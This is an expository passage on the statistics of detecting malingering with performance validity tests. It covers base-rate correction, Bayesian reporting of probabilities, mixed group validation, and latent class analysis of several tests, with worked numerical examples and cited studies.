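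At a clinic in San Francisco, by contrast, only 2% of 150 consecutive litigants met a standard of three failed PVTs or one score below chance. They usually took about three PVTs, so most had to fail all of them to meet the first criterion. Plaintiffs' lawyers had referred 87% of these litigants, which could also have lowered the rate. In Kentucky, the odds of being classed as malingering were about half as high for people referred by their own lawyer as for those referred by the opposing side. The San Francisco clinic found no such difference, but defence lawyers had referred only 20 of its litigants.

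### Failure rates used as base rates

Nearly all of these base rates are failure rates or come from classifications that rely on failures, so they need the same correction as any other failure rate before they go into Bayes' rule.

Suppose 40% of a group of claimants fail a PVT with a sensitivity of 0.69. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives a different base rate for each possible specificity, and the specificity also changes the likelihood ratio.

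| Specificity | Corrected base rate | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Probability after a failure | Same, using 40% uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 41% | 3.5 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 51% | 6.9 | 88% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 55% | 13.8 | 94% | 90% |

Leaving out the correction causes only a limited error here, because the failure rate is high and misses offset the false positives. The error would be much larger in a group where 15% fail. At a specificity of 0.90, the probability after a failure would be 39% with the correction and 55% without it.

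The malingering criteria and practitioners' judgments behind these base rates rely partly on PVTs, so the correction can't remove errors they share with those tests. If honest people with poor concentration fail most PVTs, they will raise both the published base rate and the apparent sensitivity, and the two figures will seem to support each other.

Scores below chance partly solve this problem, because they set a minimum for how many people avoided right answers. If Chafetz's 24 definite malingerers all scored below chance, and each claimant had only one opportunity to do so at the 5% significance level, the minimum is 10% of the 161 claimants, before allowing for sampling error.

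### Reporting a range

Mossman and Hart argued in 1996 that courts should get a Bayesian interpretation of malingering tests. *Interpreting clinical evidence of malingering* (Mossman, 2000) criticizes the usual alternatives. An expert who gives an opinion "with reasonable medical certainty" leaves the court with little idea of how much confidence the opinion deserves. An expert who testifies that someone behaves like known malingerers doesn't answer the court's question of how likely this person is to be malingering.

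The expert first has to choose a reference group, the people whose base rate they will apply to the examinee. The group should match the examinee on facts known before the test, such as the setting, the incentive and the type of injury, because base rates can differ widely with these facts. In one study that Young tabulates, 34 of 77 people with mild head injuries met the malingering criteria (44%), but only 7 of 49 with moderate or severe ones did (14%). In another, the rate was 17% for psychiatric complaints and 42% for neurological ones. A single figure for "forensic cases" would be wrong for most of these people.

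A narrower group isn't always better, because it contains fewer people, which makes its rate less certain, and a high failure rate may reflect false positives. In the Kentucky practice, people without a college degree had about twice the odds of being classed as malingering. They may have feigned more often, or some of the tests may have been harder for them. If the tests were harder, the expert should assume a lower specificity for a less educated examinee, which makes a failure weaker evidence, instead of raising the base rate, which would make the failure look like stronger evidence.

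The expert could next choose a range for the base rate. For a claimant with a mild head injury, it might run from 20%, a little below the recalculated average of Young's studies, to 50%, roughly the base rate that a 40% failure rate gives after correction. The likelihood ratio could range from 3.6, the figure from the earlier example after researchers restored the excluded cases, to the usual 6.9. After a failure, the probability of invalid performance is 47% using the lowest values and 87% using the highest. The expert could report both probabilities and explain that they refer to invalid performance, not malingering.

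Even without doubts about who was excluded, the published accuracy is uncertain because validation samples are small. *The meaning of malingering data* (Mossman, 2000) describes how to calculate confidence intervals for the final probability and argues that test developers could do this without unusual effort. For example, if a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.90 came from 100 invalid and 100 valid cases, the standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of 3.8 to 12.6 for the likelihood ratio of a failure. At a base rate of 15%, the probability that a person who fails is an invalid case is then between 40% and 69%. At a base rate of 40%, it is between 72% and 89%. These intervals don't overlap, so in this example the choice of base rate matters more than the sampling error.

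An expert can use evidence besides test scores. Mossman also works through examples in which interview findings change the probability that a defendant is feigning incompetence to stand trial. But the expert has to avoid counting a fact twice. If the expert has already used a pending lawsuit to choose the reference group, they can't use it again to raise the probability.

An expert who picks one base rate without disclosing it hides a choice that experts for the insurer and the claimant would probably make differently. Reporting a range as wide as 47% to 87% avoids this, though it may disappoint a judge who wants a yes or no.

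### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

When the condition is very rare, a failure can be almost no evidence against any one person. The best-known example is from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detector tests for the US government. It describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and a polygraph with two possible cutoffs.

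| Cutoff | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Set to spare loyal employees | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5% |

The lenient cutoff produces far fewer false alarms among loyal employees, but it misses eight of the ten spies. About 19 in 20 of the people it flags are still innocent.

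At the first cutoff, the imagined polygraph has a likelihood ratio of 5, not much worse than the 6.9 of a PVT with the usual accuracy. That PVT would catch seven of the ten spies and flag 999 loyal employees. At this base rate, the likelihood ratio would have to be 999 for half of the people flagged to be spies.

Real screening is harder still. The National Research Council points out that screening doesn't investigate a specific event, so examiners have to ask general questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Without clear criteria for a "yes", even the employee may not know which answer is honest.

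### How probable is probable enough

An employer might reasonably look into all 1,606 people who failed at the first cutoff, but firing them all would be absurd. The probability is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how much harm a mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that a performance was invalid. Let D be the harm of wrongly doubting an honest person, and M the harm of missing an invalid performance. Acting on the failure has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, because it does harm only if the person was honest. Not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when the second cost is larger, which rearranges to

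**p > D ÷ (D + M)**

The last column below gives the lowest base rate at which a single PVT failure, with a likelihood ratio of 6.9, reaches the threshold.

| Harm of a wrong doubt, compared with a miss | Probability needed to act | Base rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% | 7% |
| Equally bad | 50% | 13% |
| Three times as bad | 75% | 30% |
| Nine times as bad | 90% | 57% |

A clinician's decision whether to repeat the tests on another day is near the top of the table. One failure is enough to justify a repeat at either of the rival base rates, because a needless repeat takes an afternoon, whereas relying on invalid scores could lead to the wrong treatment. The decision whether to call a claimant a fraud is near the bottom, and one failure isn't enough for it at a base rate of 15%, 40% or even 50%. For that decision, p also has to be the probability of malingering, which is lower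 than the probability of invalid scores.

Whether the base rate is 15% or 40% changes the decision only when the threshold for doubting someone lies between 55% and 82%, which means that wrongly doubting someone is between 1.2 and 4.6 times as bad as missing a case of malingering. Many decisions about benefits may fall in that range, but psychologists can often decide what to do without settling the base rate.

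The threshold depends on the harm done by one mistake of each kind, so estimates of the total cost of malingering don't help to set it. One such estimate is $20 billion for US Social Security in 2011. That total depends on how many claimants malinger, which p already reflects.

### Malingering claims against insanity defendants

Denno (2026) warns in *An Empirical Study of Malingering in Insanity Cases Across Twelve Decades* that a false finding of malingering can lead to a longer sentence for a criminal defendant or to a sick person being refused treatment. The study examined 3,108 American cases from 1900 to 2020 that involved both neuroscientific evidence and an insanity issue. Malingering came up in 302 of them and affected the judgment in 212 (70.2%). Courts ruled outright that the defendant had malingered in 67 cases and found no malingering in only 28.

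The 70% doesn't show that the claims changed the verdicts. It includes cases where malingering played a minor part, and insanity defences usually fail anyway. Denno also drew her cases from legal databases, which don't cover every trial. Her figures don't supply a base rate either. The 67 rulings are 22% of the cases in which someone raised malingering and 2% of all the insanity cases, but a court's ruling, like a failed PVT, doesn't establish who was feigning.

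Neuropsychological testing related to malingering took place in only 27.2% of these 302 cases, so most had no PVT result to interpret. The cases without testing relied mainly on experts' opinions and witnesses' observations. An expert's opinion also has a false positive rate, but no validation study has measured it for the particular expert in court, so there is no likelihood ratio to use in Bayes' rule.

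One of Denno's cases, *Brown v. Sternes*, shows how such an opinion can go wrong. Brown had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, but his lawyer did not give his medical records to the court-appointed experts. They reported that he was feigning, and the trial court believed them. Every expert who later examined him with his full history found schizophrenia and no sign of malingering. The federal appeals court called the original conclusion "particularly dubious" for a man who had so recently received that diagnosis. In Bayesian terms, the first experts used defendants in general as their reference group, when they should have used defendants with a documented psychotic illness.

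## Estimating test accuracy from groups with different base rates

A researcher who trusts the base rates of two groups can use them, along with each group's failure rate, to estimate a test's accuracy. This reverses the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses a test's accuracy to estimate a base rate. Robyn Dawes and Paul Meehl published the method, called mixed group validation, in 1966. Each group may contain both valid and invalid performers, and the researcher doesn't need to know which examinees are which.

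Meehl's *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion* describes researchers who have plausible reasons to think people fall into distinct classes but no powerful way to sort them. His example is a newly reported disease that physicians know only as a set of signs and symptoms. Frederick's *Mixed group validation* (2000) proposed the method for malingering research, where people's true status is just as hard to establish.

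### A straight line through two groups

Rearranging the identity behind the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives

**failure rate = false positive rate + base rate × (sensitivity − false positive rate)**

The failure rate plotted against the base rate is a straight line. When the base rate is zero, every failure is a false positive, so the height of the line is the false positive rate. When the base rate is 100%, everyone performs invalidly, so the height is the sensitivity. Two groups with different base rates give two points, which are enough to draw the line and extend it to both ends.

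Suppose one group has a base rate of 10% and a failure rate of 16%, and another has a base rate of 50% and a failure rate of 40%. The base rate rises by 40 points and the failure rate by 24, so the slope is 24 ÷ 40, or 0.6. At a base rate of 0%, the failure rate would be 6 points lower than in the first group, which gives a false positive rate of 10%. At a base rate of 100%, it would be 60 points higher than at 0%, which gives a sensitivity of 70%.

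Researchers had long compared groups that they expected to differ in malingering, a design known as differential prevalence. In *Symptom overreporting in combat veterans evaluated for PTSD*, Frueh, Gold and De Arellano compared the questionnaire answers of 165 veterans according to whether they were seeking compensation. A difference between such groups suggests that a scale responds to something connected with incentives, but it doesn't measure the scale's sensitivity or specificity. Frederick argues that mixed group validation meets all the criticisms of this design that Richard Rogers had listed. Mixed group validation can estimate sensitivity and specificity from the comparison, but the researcher must be able to say how many people in each group were malingering.

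### Errors in the base rates

If the researcher had assumed a base rate of 30% for the second group, the slope would have been 24 ÷ 20, or 1.2. The false positive rate would then be 4% and the sensitivity 124%, which is impossible. The table shows the results of other assumptions, with the first group's base rate fixed at 10% and the failure rates unchanged.

| Assumed base rate of the second group | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a failure |
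|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 124% | none |
| 40% | 8% | 88% | 11 |
| 50% | 10% | 70% | 7 |
| 60% | 11% | 59% | 5.3 |
| 70% | 12% | 52% | 4.3 |

Only assumed base rates below about 36% give an impossible answer. If the true rate is 50%, a researcher who assumes 40% will report a sensitivity of 88%, and one who assumes 70% will report 52%. Neither could detect the error from the data. In this example, assuming too large a gap between the groups makes the test look worse but never produces an impossible figure.

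An error that shifts both base rates by the same amount matters much less, because the slope depends only on the difference between them. If the true base rates were 15% and 55% instead of 10% and 50%, the false positive rate would be 7% and the sensitivity 67%, each three points below its estimate.

With a third group, the researcher can check whether the three points lie on a line. This check won't reveal the common mistake of using the groups' failure rates on an older PVT as their base rates, without correcting for that test's errors. Suppose the older test has a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 90%. Groups with true base rates of 10%, 30% and 50% would have failure rates of 15.9%, 27.7% and 39.5% on it. On a new test with a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, their failure rates would be 16%, 28% and 40%. Plotting the new rates against the old ones gives a straight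 line, and extending it to base rates of 0% and 100% gives a false positive rate of −0.2% and a sensitivity of 101.5%. The new test looks flawless because it makes errors at almost the same rates as the old one. In real data, sampling error would hide the fact that both estimates fall slightly outside the possible range.

### Errors from unequal accuracy

The method also assumes that the test has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group. This is hard to arrange, because whatever makes malingering more common in one group may also change how people fail the test.

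Coaching, for example, can make a test less sensitive in one group than in another. Mossman, Wygant and colleagues (2017), in *Trial 1 versus Trial 2 of the Test of Memory Malingering*, suggest that some examinees or their lawyers learn about validity tests from legal citations and websites such as Wikipedia. Suppose the TOMM detects 70% of invalid performers in an ordinary clinic with a base rate of 10%, but only 55% in a group of litigants with a base rate of 50%. With a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, the failure rates are 16% and 32.5%. The line through these two points gives a sensitivity of 53%, which is lower than the true figure in either group, and a false positive rate of 12%.

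Unequal false positive rates can be more misleading. If honest litigants fail 20% of the time, perhaps because they are in pain, and sensitivity is 70% in both groups, the litigants' failure rate rises to 45%. The estimated sensitivity is then 81% and the estimated false positive rate is 9%. Both estimates make the test look more accurate, even though it has become less accurate for litigants.

Groups chosen for their incentives often differ in other ways. Mossman and colleagues studied 1,198 people with compensation claims, lawsuits and similar cases, of whom 148 had a first language other than English. These 148 took the tests in English, and their mean IQ was 83, compared with 99 for the native speakers. A researcher whose litigant group included many more such people than her clinic group could not safely assume that the test had equal specificity in both. The same problem arises with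 mild and severe head injuries, which a researcher might compare because their malingering rates appear to differ so much. Severe injuries are more likely to make an honest patient fail, and extra false positives in the severe group, which appears to have the lower base rate, would make the test look worse than it is.

Adding a third group may not reveal any of these problems. In the example with more false positives among litigants, suppose the third group has a base rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 10%. Its failure rate is 28%, while the line through the other two groups predicts 30.5%. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of that 2.5-point gap is about 5.5 points. The researcher would need about 1,900 people per group for the gap to equal two standard errors, even though the false positive rate among litigants is double that in the other groups.

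### The Rey 15-Item test

Frederick applied the method to the Rey 15-Item Memory Test, one of the oldest and simplest validity tests. The examinee looks briefly at a card with 15 items and then reproduces as many as possible from memory. The task sounds hard but is easy, because most of the items belong to familiar sequences such as A, B, C and 1, 2, 3. Using data from 723 criminal defendants awaiting trial, Frederick obtained a higher sensitivity and a lower false positive rate than earlier studies with labelled groups had found. He also ran a computer simulation and concluded from it that the procedure is sound.

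One possible reason for the better figures is that the earlier studies had mislabelled some people. Frederick says that mixed group validation can use a relatively weak indicator to validate a better one. For example, if 1,000 people with a 30% base rate of invalid performance take the usual PVT, which has a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.90, 75% of those who fail and 13% of those who pass will be invalid performers. A better test that catches 80% of invalid performers and fails 5% of valid ones will fail 61% of the first group and 15% of the second. A researcher who treats the old PVT as a perfect criterion will report 61% and 15% as the better test's sensitivity and false positive rate, but one who enters base rates of 75% and 13% will recover the true 80% and 5%.

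This explanation predicts Frederick's result. But setting the base rates too close together also raises the estimated sensitivity and lowers the estimated false positive rate, as the 40% row of the table shows. We therefore can't tell from the improvement whether the old labels or the new base rates were wrong. We can't find out from a simulation either, because the programmer sets the base rates.

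The example also assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors (conditional independence). When a researcher forms groups by an earlier test result, the new test is equally accurate in both groups only if this assumption holds. Suppose that honest people who failed the old PVT have a 30% chance of failing the new one, perhaps because of poor memory, while the average for all honest people remains 5%. The same calculation then gives a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate below 1%. Forming groups by a weak indicator of a different kind, such as the type of legal case, avoids some of this overlap in errors.

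Frederick and Stephen Bowden later argued in *Evaluating constructs represented by symptom validity tests in forensic neuropsychological assessment* (2009) that the Rey test is best understood as an "intention test", which captures what test takers intend. The reasoning is that the right-hand end of the line shows the test's sensitivity to whatever the base rates count. A researcher who enters rates of intentional feigning, rather than rates of invalid performance from any cause, therefore gets the test's sensitivity to intentional feigning.

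However, a good fit is limited evidence for either interpretation. Intentional feigning and careless effort probably both become more common as incentives grow. If their rates rise in proportion from group to group, failure rates will form a straight line when plotted against either one. Frederick and Bowden would need groups in which one is common without the other, such as bored volunteers with no reason to fail.

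A companion article, *The test validation summary* (Frederick and Bowden, 2009), proposes a single graph that shows a cutoff's sensitivity and false positive rate along with its predictive values at every base rate. Readers can look up the predictive values for their own clinic's base rate, but these are only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and false positive rate used to draw the graph.

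### How many people the method needs

In *Considerations Underlying the Use of Mixed Group Validation*, Jewsbury and Bowden (2013) described the research design that keeps error lowest, tested the method's assumptions on clinical data and looked for signs of violations in published studies. They concluded that the method is "not generally superior" to known-groups studies, but can be appropriate when researchers have properly considered the assumptions and the standard error. In *A Description of Mixed Group Validation*, Jewsbury and Bowden (2014) specified the standard error and recommended sample sizes for different conditions. Paul Jewsbury later answered Leonhard's statistical criticisms.

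The main reason that the method needs so many people is that it extends a line beyond the data. If B₁ and B₂ are the two base rates, F₁ and F₂ the failure rates, and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes, and the researcher knows both base rates exactly, then

**variance of the sensitivity = [(1 − B₁)² × F₂(1 − F₂)/n₂ + (1 − B₂)² × F₁(1 − F₁)/n₁] ÷ (B₂ − B₁)²**

The variance formula divides by the square of the gap between the base rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the variance. The table is for a test with 70% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. The last column gives the group size needed to estimate the sensitivity as precisely as a perfect known-groups study with 100 people per group.

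| Base rates | Standard error of sensitivity, 100 per group | Standard error of false positive rate, 100 per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% (known groups) | 4.6 points | 3.0 points | 100 |
| 5% and 90% | 5.4 points | 3.6 points | 138 |
| 10% and 50% | 11.9 points | 4.7 points | 679 |
| 20% and 40% | 22.7 points | 9.5 points | 2,445 |

In the last row, a researcher with 100 people per group would get a negative false positive rate about one time in seven, even with correct base rates and equal accuracy across groups. So an impossible estimate means that an assumption is false if the groups are very large, but may be due to chance if they are small.

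*A Description of Mixed Group Validation* concludes that the method always has a wider margin of error than known-groups validation and works best when the design comes close to one with known groups. The pattern in the table matches both conclusions. The article also concludes that researchers may be able to detect violated assumptions only when the violations are severe, and that how much a violation distorts the results depends on the base rates as well as its size.

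The comparison with known groups is a little unfair, though, because it takes the labels in those studies as correct.

### A Bayesian version

By 2015, simulation studies had shown that typical uses of the method could give vague, biased or logically impossible results. In *A Bayesian approach to mixed group validation of performance validity tests*, Mossman, Miller and colleagues (2015) offered a version designed to avoid these problems. Like Gelman and Carpenter's analysis of the antibody survey, it gives every unknown quantity a starting distribution, which keeps sensitivity and specificity between 0% and 100%.

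A researcher can also give the base rates distributions, so that uncertainty about them carries through to the accuracy estimates. In the example with failure rates of 16% and 40%, suppose she believes the second group's base rate is between 40% and 60%. The sensitivity could then be anywhere from 59% to 88%. Testing more people would not narrow that range much, so the interval she reports should stay wide even with a large sample. If she had allowed for base rates as low as 20%, large samples would have ruled out those below about 36%, because no possible accuracy figures could produce the observed failure rates at those base rates.

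Restricting the estimates to between 0% and 100% also removes a warning. Suppose the researcher is certain that the second group's base rate is 30%, and has 100 people in each group. The ordinary method gives a sensitivity of 124%, so she knows something is wrong. With the restriction, the best fit is a sensitivity of 100% and a false positive rate of about 9%. Those values predict failure rates of 18% and 36%, close enough to the observed 16% and 40% that she might conclude the test is excellent. An estimate very close to 0% or 100% in a Bayesian analysis therefore deserves as much suspicion as an impossible one in the ordinary method.

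Mossman and colleagues applied their approach to published data on the TOMM and examined how study population and litigation status relate to its accuracy. The simple method has to assume that such factors make no difference. They report that their findings agree with earlier publications, and stress that they did not have to guess individual examinees' intentions or assume that volunteers fake as litigants do. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, because estimates from mixed groups and from instructed volunteers have different sources of error. It would be less reassuring if the beliefs about base rates came from studies that had used the TOMM or similar tests to classify people.

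### When it is worth using

This method is most promising for correcting a known-groups study whose labels are mostly right. Suppose the malingering criteria are correct for 90% of the people in each group, and the test's real sensitivity and false positive rate are 70% and 10%. Taking the labels at face value gives estimates of 64% and 16%. Using base rates of 90% and 10% instead of 100% and 0% gives the right figures on average, as long as the labelling errors are unrelated to the test. With 100 people per group, this raises the standard error of the sensitivity only from 4.8 to 5.4 percentage points. The correction helps even if it is too small. If only 80% of the "malingering" group really performed invalidly, the face-value sensitivity would be 58%, and assuming 90% would give 63%.

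The method is a poor choice for two ordinary clinical groups whose base rates differ by 20 points and were estimated by surveying practitioners' opinions. An estimate from such a survey could easily be off by 10 points, which could shrink the gap to 10 points or widen it to 30.

Readers can test a published result if it reports both base rates and both failure rates, the only four numbers the calculation needs. They can change each base rate by a plausible amount and redo the calculation. If the sensitivity changes from 59% to 88%, or goes above 100%, the original figure mostly reflects the choice of base rates. Researchers who can't narrow the base rates enough may do better to give each person several tests and estimate the base rate along with the accuracy, as Mossman and colleagues did with the TOMM in 2017.

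## Using several tests on the same people

If the same people take several tests, a researcher can count how many people fail each test and how often the failures coincide. These counts can be enough to estimate both the base rate and the tests' accuracy without labelled cases. Statisticians call this method latent class analysis because it infers hidden ("latent") groups from the patterns of results.

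### Failures that coincide

Suppose 1,000 people take two tests and 277 fail each. If the failures were unrelated, about 77 people would fail both (27.7% of 277). If 150 do, there are 73 more double failures than chance would produce. Latent class analysis attributes this whole excess to a mixture of two groups, one that often fails both tests and one that rarely does. Within each group it assumes conditional independence, so the tests' errors are unrelated. Then

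**share failing both − share expected by chance = B × (1 − B) × G₁ × G₂**

where B is the base rate and each G is one test's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. With a base rate of 30% and the usual accuracy (0.69 and 0.90), the excess is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.59 × 0.59 = 0.073, which matches the 73 people.

Other values also fit the same results, because two tests give only three independent frequencies (the shares failing both, only the first and only the second) for five unknowns: one base rate, two sensitivities and two specificities. Even if the two tests are equally accurate, all three rows of the table predict 277 failures on each test and 150 people failing both. Their predictions differ only in how many people would fail all three tests if a third, equally accurate test were added.

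| Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fail both of two tests | Fail all of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 86% | 150 | 112 |
| 30% | 69% | 90% | 150 | 99 |
| 50% | 55% | 99% | 150 | 82 |

Three tests give seven frequencies for seven unknowns, so the researcher can solve for all of them. If the middle row is true, 1,000 examinees give a standard error of only about three percentage points for the base rate. The equations always have a second, mirror-image solution, here a base rate of 70% with a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 31%, which the researcher rejects by assuming that the tests work better than chance.

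Hui and Walter showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) that two tests can be enough if people from two populations take both, because this gives six frequencies for six unknowns. Unlike mixed group validation, this method doesn't require the researcher to know the base rates, but the base rates must differ between the populations. If they are equal, the second population repeats the information from the first, and only three of the six equations are independent. Each test must also be equally accurate in both populations, which is as doubtful here as it was for mixed groups.

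### What the hidden group contains

Mossman and colleagues applied latent class analysis to validity tests in 2012, and again in 2017 to the 1,198 people with compensation claims and lawsuits. All of them had taken the TOMM, the Word Memory Test and the Computerized Assessment of Response Bias, and 70% had also taken a fourth measure. The researchers estimated accuracy at several cutoffs instead of using only pass or fail, which gave them many more frequencies to work with. For example, three tests with four score bands each give 63 independent frequencies and only 19 unknowns.

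They concluded that even a perfect TOMM score doesn't show that someone is responding genuinely, although it makes feigning less likely than the base rate. On Trial 2, a cutoff higher than the one in the manual identified more of the people who were almost certainly feigning, with a negligible false positive rate. By combining the two trials, they could pick out a group that was 99% feigners and included about two-thirds of all feigners.

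These results depend on calling one of the hidden groups "feigners". The analysis identifies only a group of people who tend to do badly on several tests at once. They could be feigning, but they could also be distracted by pain, exhausted, or struggling with tests in a second language. The researchers had some grounds for their label, because all the examinees lived in the community and only 17 had a primary diagnosis of head injury or another neurological condition. Earlier examinations of those 17 had found no impairment severe enough to keep them from work. Severe memory loss is therefore an unlikely explanation for most failures. Pain or distress could still explain some, since 32% of the sample had been diagnosed with chronic pain, 30% with anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, and 17% with depression.

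There may also be more than two kinds of examinee. Leonhard's (2023) *Review of Statistical and Methodological Issues in the Forensic Prediction of Malingering* describes a continuum that runs from a college athlete who hides the effects of a concussion to stay on the team, through honest examinees and people who embellish mild symptoms so that nobody overlooks them, to people who invent severe symptoms. A model with two groups has to put the embellishers in one or the other, and the reported base rate depends on which group it puts them in.

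The choice of tests also affects what an analysis can show. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation* (Dong, Koerts and colleagues, 2023) found that underperforming on tests and overreporting symptoms were largely separate among 464 people assessed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). An analysis based only on PVTs would therefore miss many people who exaggerate only on questionnaires. *Use of Latent Class Analysis to define groups* (Morin and Axelrod, 2017) included measures of cognition and emotional functioning along with both kinds of validity test. These additional measures make it easier to see what else the members of a hidden group have in common, but they can't show their motives.

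### Two groups from a single test

Ortega and colleagues looked for hidden groups in the scores on one test, a 45-item picture recognition task like the TOMM. The failure rate on one test can't separate the unknowns, but the full set of scores may form two clusters. Their model assumes that honest people have an average accuracy above chance, that malingerers have a lower average, and that individuals vary around their group's average. It estimates each person's probability of belonging to the malingering group.

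In the first experiment, ten students did their best and scored 44 or 45. Of twelve told to fake, ten scored between 6 and 35, and the other two ignored the instructions and scored 44. The model assigned all ten fakers to the malingering group with near certainty, and gave the two who ignored the instructions a probability below 1% of belonging to it. The below-chance rule identified only two of the ten fakers.

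The second experiment compared twelve stroke patients with twelve students whom the researchers had coached, for example by advising them not to exaggerate too obviously. The below-chance rule caught none of the students. The model gave every student at least a 94% probability of malingering, and no patient more than about 10%. It correctly estimated a base rate of 50%, with an interval from 33% to 67%. The starting distribution for the base rate was also centred on 50%, so the estimate's accuracy wasn't due to the data alone.

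A simple cutoff of 40 would have classified everyone equally well, because the coached students scored between 23 and 37 and the patients between 41 and 45. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that their malingerers were relatively easy to identify and that accuracy would probably fall in larger samples. An honest patient with dementia who scored 30 would have looked exactly like a coached student, and the model would have classified that patient as a malingerer with the same confidence.

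### When tests share their errors

Conditional independence does not hold if some honest people tend to fail every test, or if some fakers know how to pass every test. The table shows the estimates latent class analysis would produce in each situation, assuming three equally accurate tests and a sample large enough to ignore sampling error.

| Situation | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
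| Some honest people have poor memories: truth | 10% | 69% | 90% |
| Latent class estimate | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| Some fakers have learned to pass: truth | 30% | 69% | 90% |
| Latent class estimate | 21% | 94% | 90% |

In the first situation, 100 of 1,000 people perform invalidly. Another 100 are honest but have poor memories and fail each test half the time. The remaining 800 fail each test 5% of the time, so the average false positive rate is 10%. The analysis puts most of the people with poor memories in the same hidden group as the invalid performers. As a result, its estimate of the base rate is nearly double the true rate. It also overestimates the tests' specificity, because it counts many false positives as true positives.

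In the second situation, 90 of 300 invalid performers recognise the tests and fail no more often than honest people. The other 210 fail each test 94% of the time. The analysis counts the 90 as honest, so it underestimates the number of invalid performers, and its sensitivity estimate applies only to those who don't recognise the tests.

In practice, a fourth test doesn't reveal the error in either situation, even though it gives 15 frequencies for nine unknowns and so leaves six to check the model against. In the first situation, the wrong estimates from three tests predict how many people will fail none, one, two, three or all of four tests to within three people per 1,000, a difference too small for any realistic study to detect. In the second, the coached fakers are indistinguishable from honest people on these tests, so the model fits perfectly however many tests of this kind the researcher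 adds.

Albert and Dodd showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004) that models assuming different kinds of dependence between tests can fit the same data about equally well and still give different estimates of accuracy and prevalence. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are right. A researcher can add terms for dependence to the model, but each term adds an unknown, and three tests provide only enough equations to solve the model without those terms.

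Choosing tests that are unlikely to share errors helps more. The three main tests in Mossman and colleagues' data all ask people to recognise something they have just seen, so a poor memory could affect all of them. Movement tests, such as tapping a finger quickly, differ more from these, although Leonhard thinks that attention or people's beliefs about their illness could still link them to memory tests.

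### How many failures to expect from honest people

Psychologists often give one examinee several PVTs, and the more they give, the more likely an honest person is to fail at least one. If five tests each have a false positive rate of 10% and their errors are independent, 59% of honest people (0.9⁵) will pass all five, 41% will fail at least one, and 8% will fail at least two. Dong and colleagues took 17 indicators from one two-hour battery. Under the same assumptions, 52% of honest people would fail at least two of them, although indicators from the same task can hardly be independent.

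In 2013, Berthelson and colleagues argued that giving several tests produces too many false diagnoses of malingering. They pooled studies of people who weren't seeking compensation and found an average correlation of 0.31 between tests. The right half of the table is based on this correlation and the assumption that scores are normally distributed.

| Tests taken | At least one failure, independent | At least two, independent | At least one failure, correlated | At least two, correlated |
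|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 24% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 34% | 12% |
| 7 | 52% | 15% | 41% | 17% |

When tests are correlated, fewer honest people fail just one test and more fail two, because the same people tend to fail both. Larrabee replied in 2014 that in two clinical samples without malingerers, fewer patients failed two or more tests than Berthelson's simulation predicted. He attributed the difference to honest patients' scores, which bunch near the maximum instead of following a normal distribution. This is a good reason to count failures in real patients instead of simulating them. But his result depends on having correctly identified the patients who weren't malingering, and it applies to other clinics only if their patients are similar.

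The 0.31 correlation comes only from people who weren't malingering. Leonhard objects that this makes it irrelevant, but estimating how often honest people fail several tests requires the correlation among honest people.

A failure rate based on two or more failures needs correcting like any other. Dong and colleagues cite a study in which 9.4% of 1,045 students failed at least two PVTs, and describe this as a base rate of invalid performance. Readers can't interpret that figure without knowing how many tests each student took. Assuming the usual accuracy and independent errors, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a base rate of 8.9% if each student took three tests. If each took five, it gives 1.4%, because 8.1% of honest students would fail two or more.

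Dong and colleagues also cite two samples of adults with ADHD in which the failure rate was 32% to 49% on one PVT and 19% to 27% when the researchers required failures on two. The stricter rule removes false positives but misses more invalid performers. Leonhard cites figures from Chafetz in which using three PVTs together had an average sensitivity of only 0.15.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

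Larrabee proposed in 2008 that psychologists combine failures by "chaining" likelihood ratios. They multiply the base-rate odds by the likelihood ratio of each failed test. At a base rate of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 6.9 for each test, one failure gives a 43% probability of malingering. Two failures give odds of (1 ÷ 9) × 6.9 × 6.9, or 5.3 to 1, which is a probability of 84%.

The second multiplication is correct only if the tests are conditionally independent. Otherwise, the psychologist needs the likelihood ratio of the second failure among people who failed the first test. Suppose that, among those people, 69% of invalid performers and 34.5% of honest people also fail the second test, perhaps because both tests are hard for the honest people. The second failure then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, and the probability is 61% instead of 84%.

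Chaining also leaves out the tests the examinee passed. Suppose the base rate is 40% and a claimant takes seven PVTs, failing two and passing five. Chaining the two failures gives a probability of 97%. But each pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.34. If the tests are conditionally independent, including the five passes reduces the probability to 13%, because someone who fails each test 69% of the time would usually fail about five of the seven.

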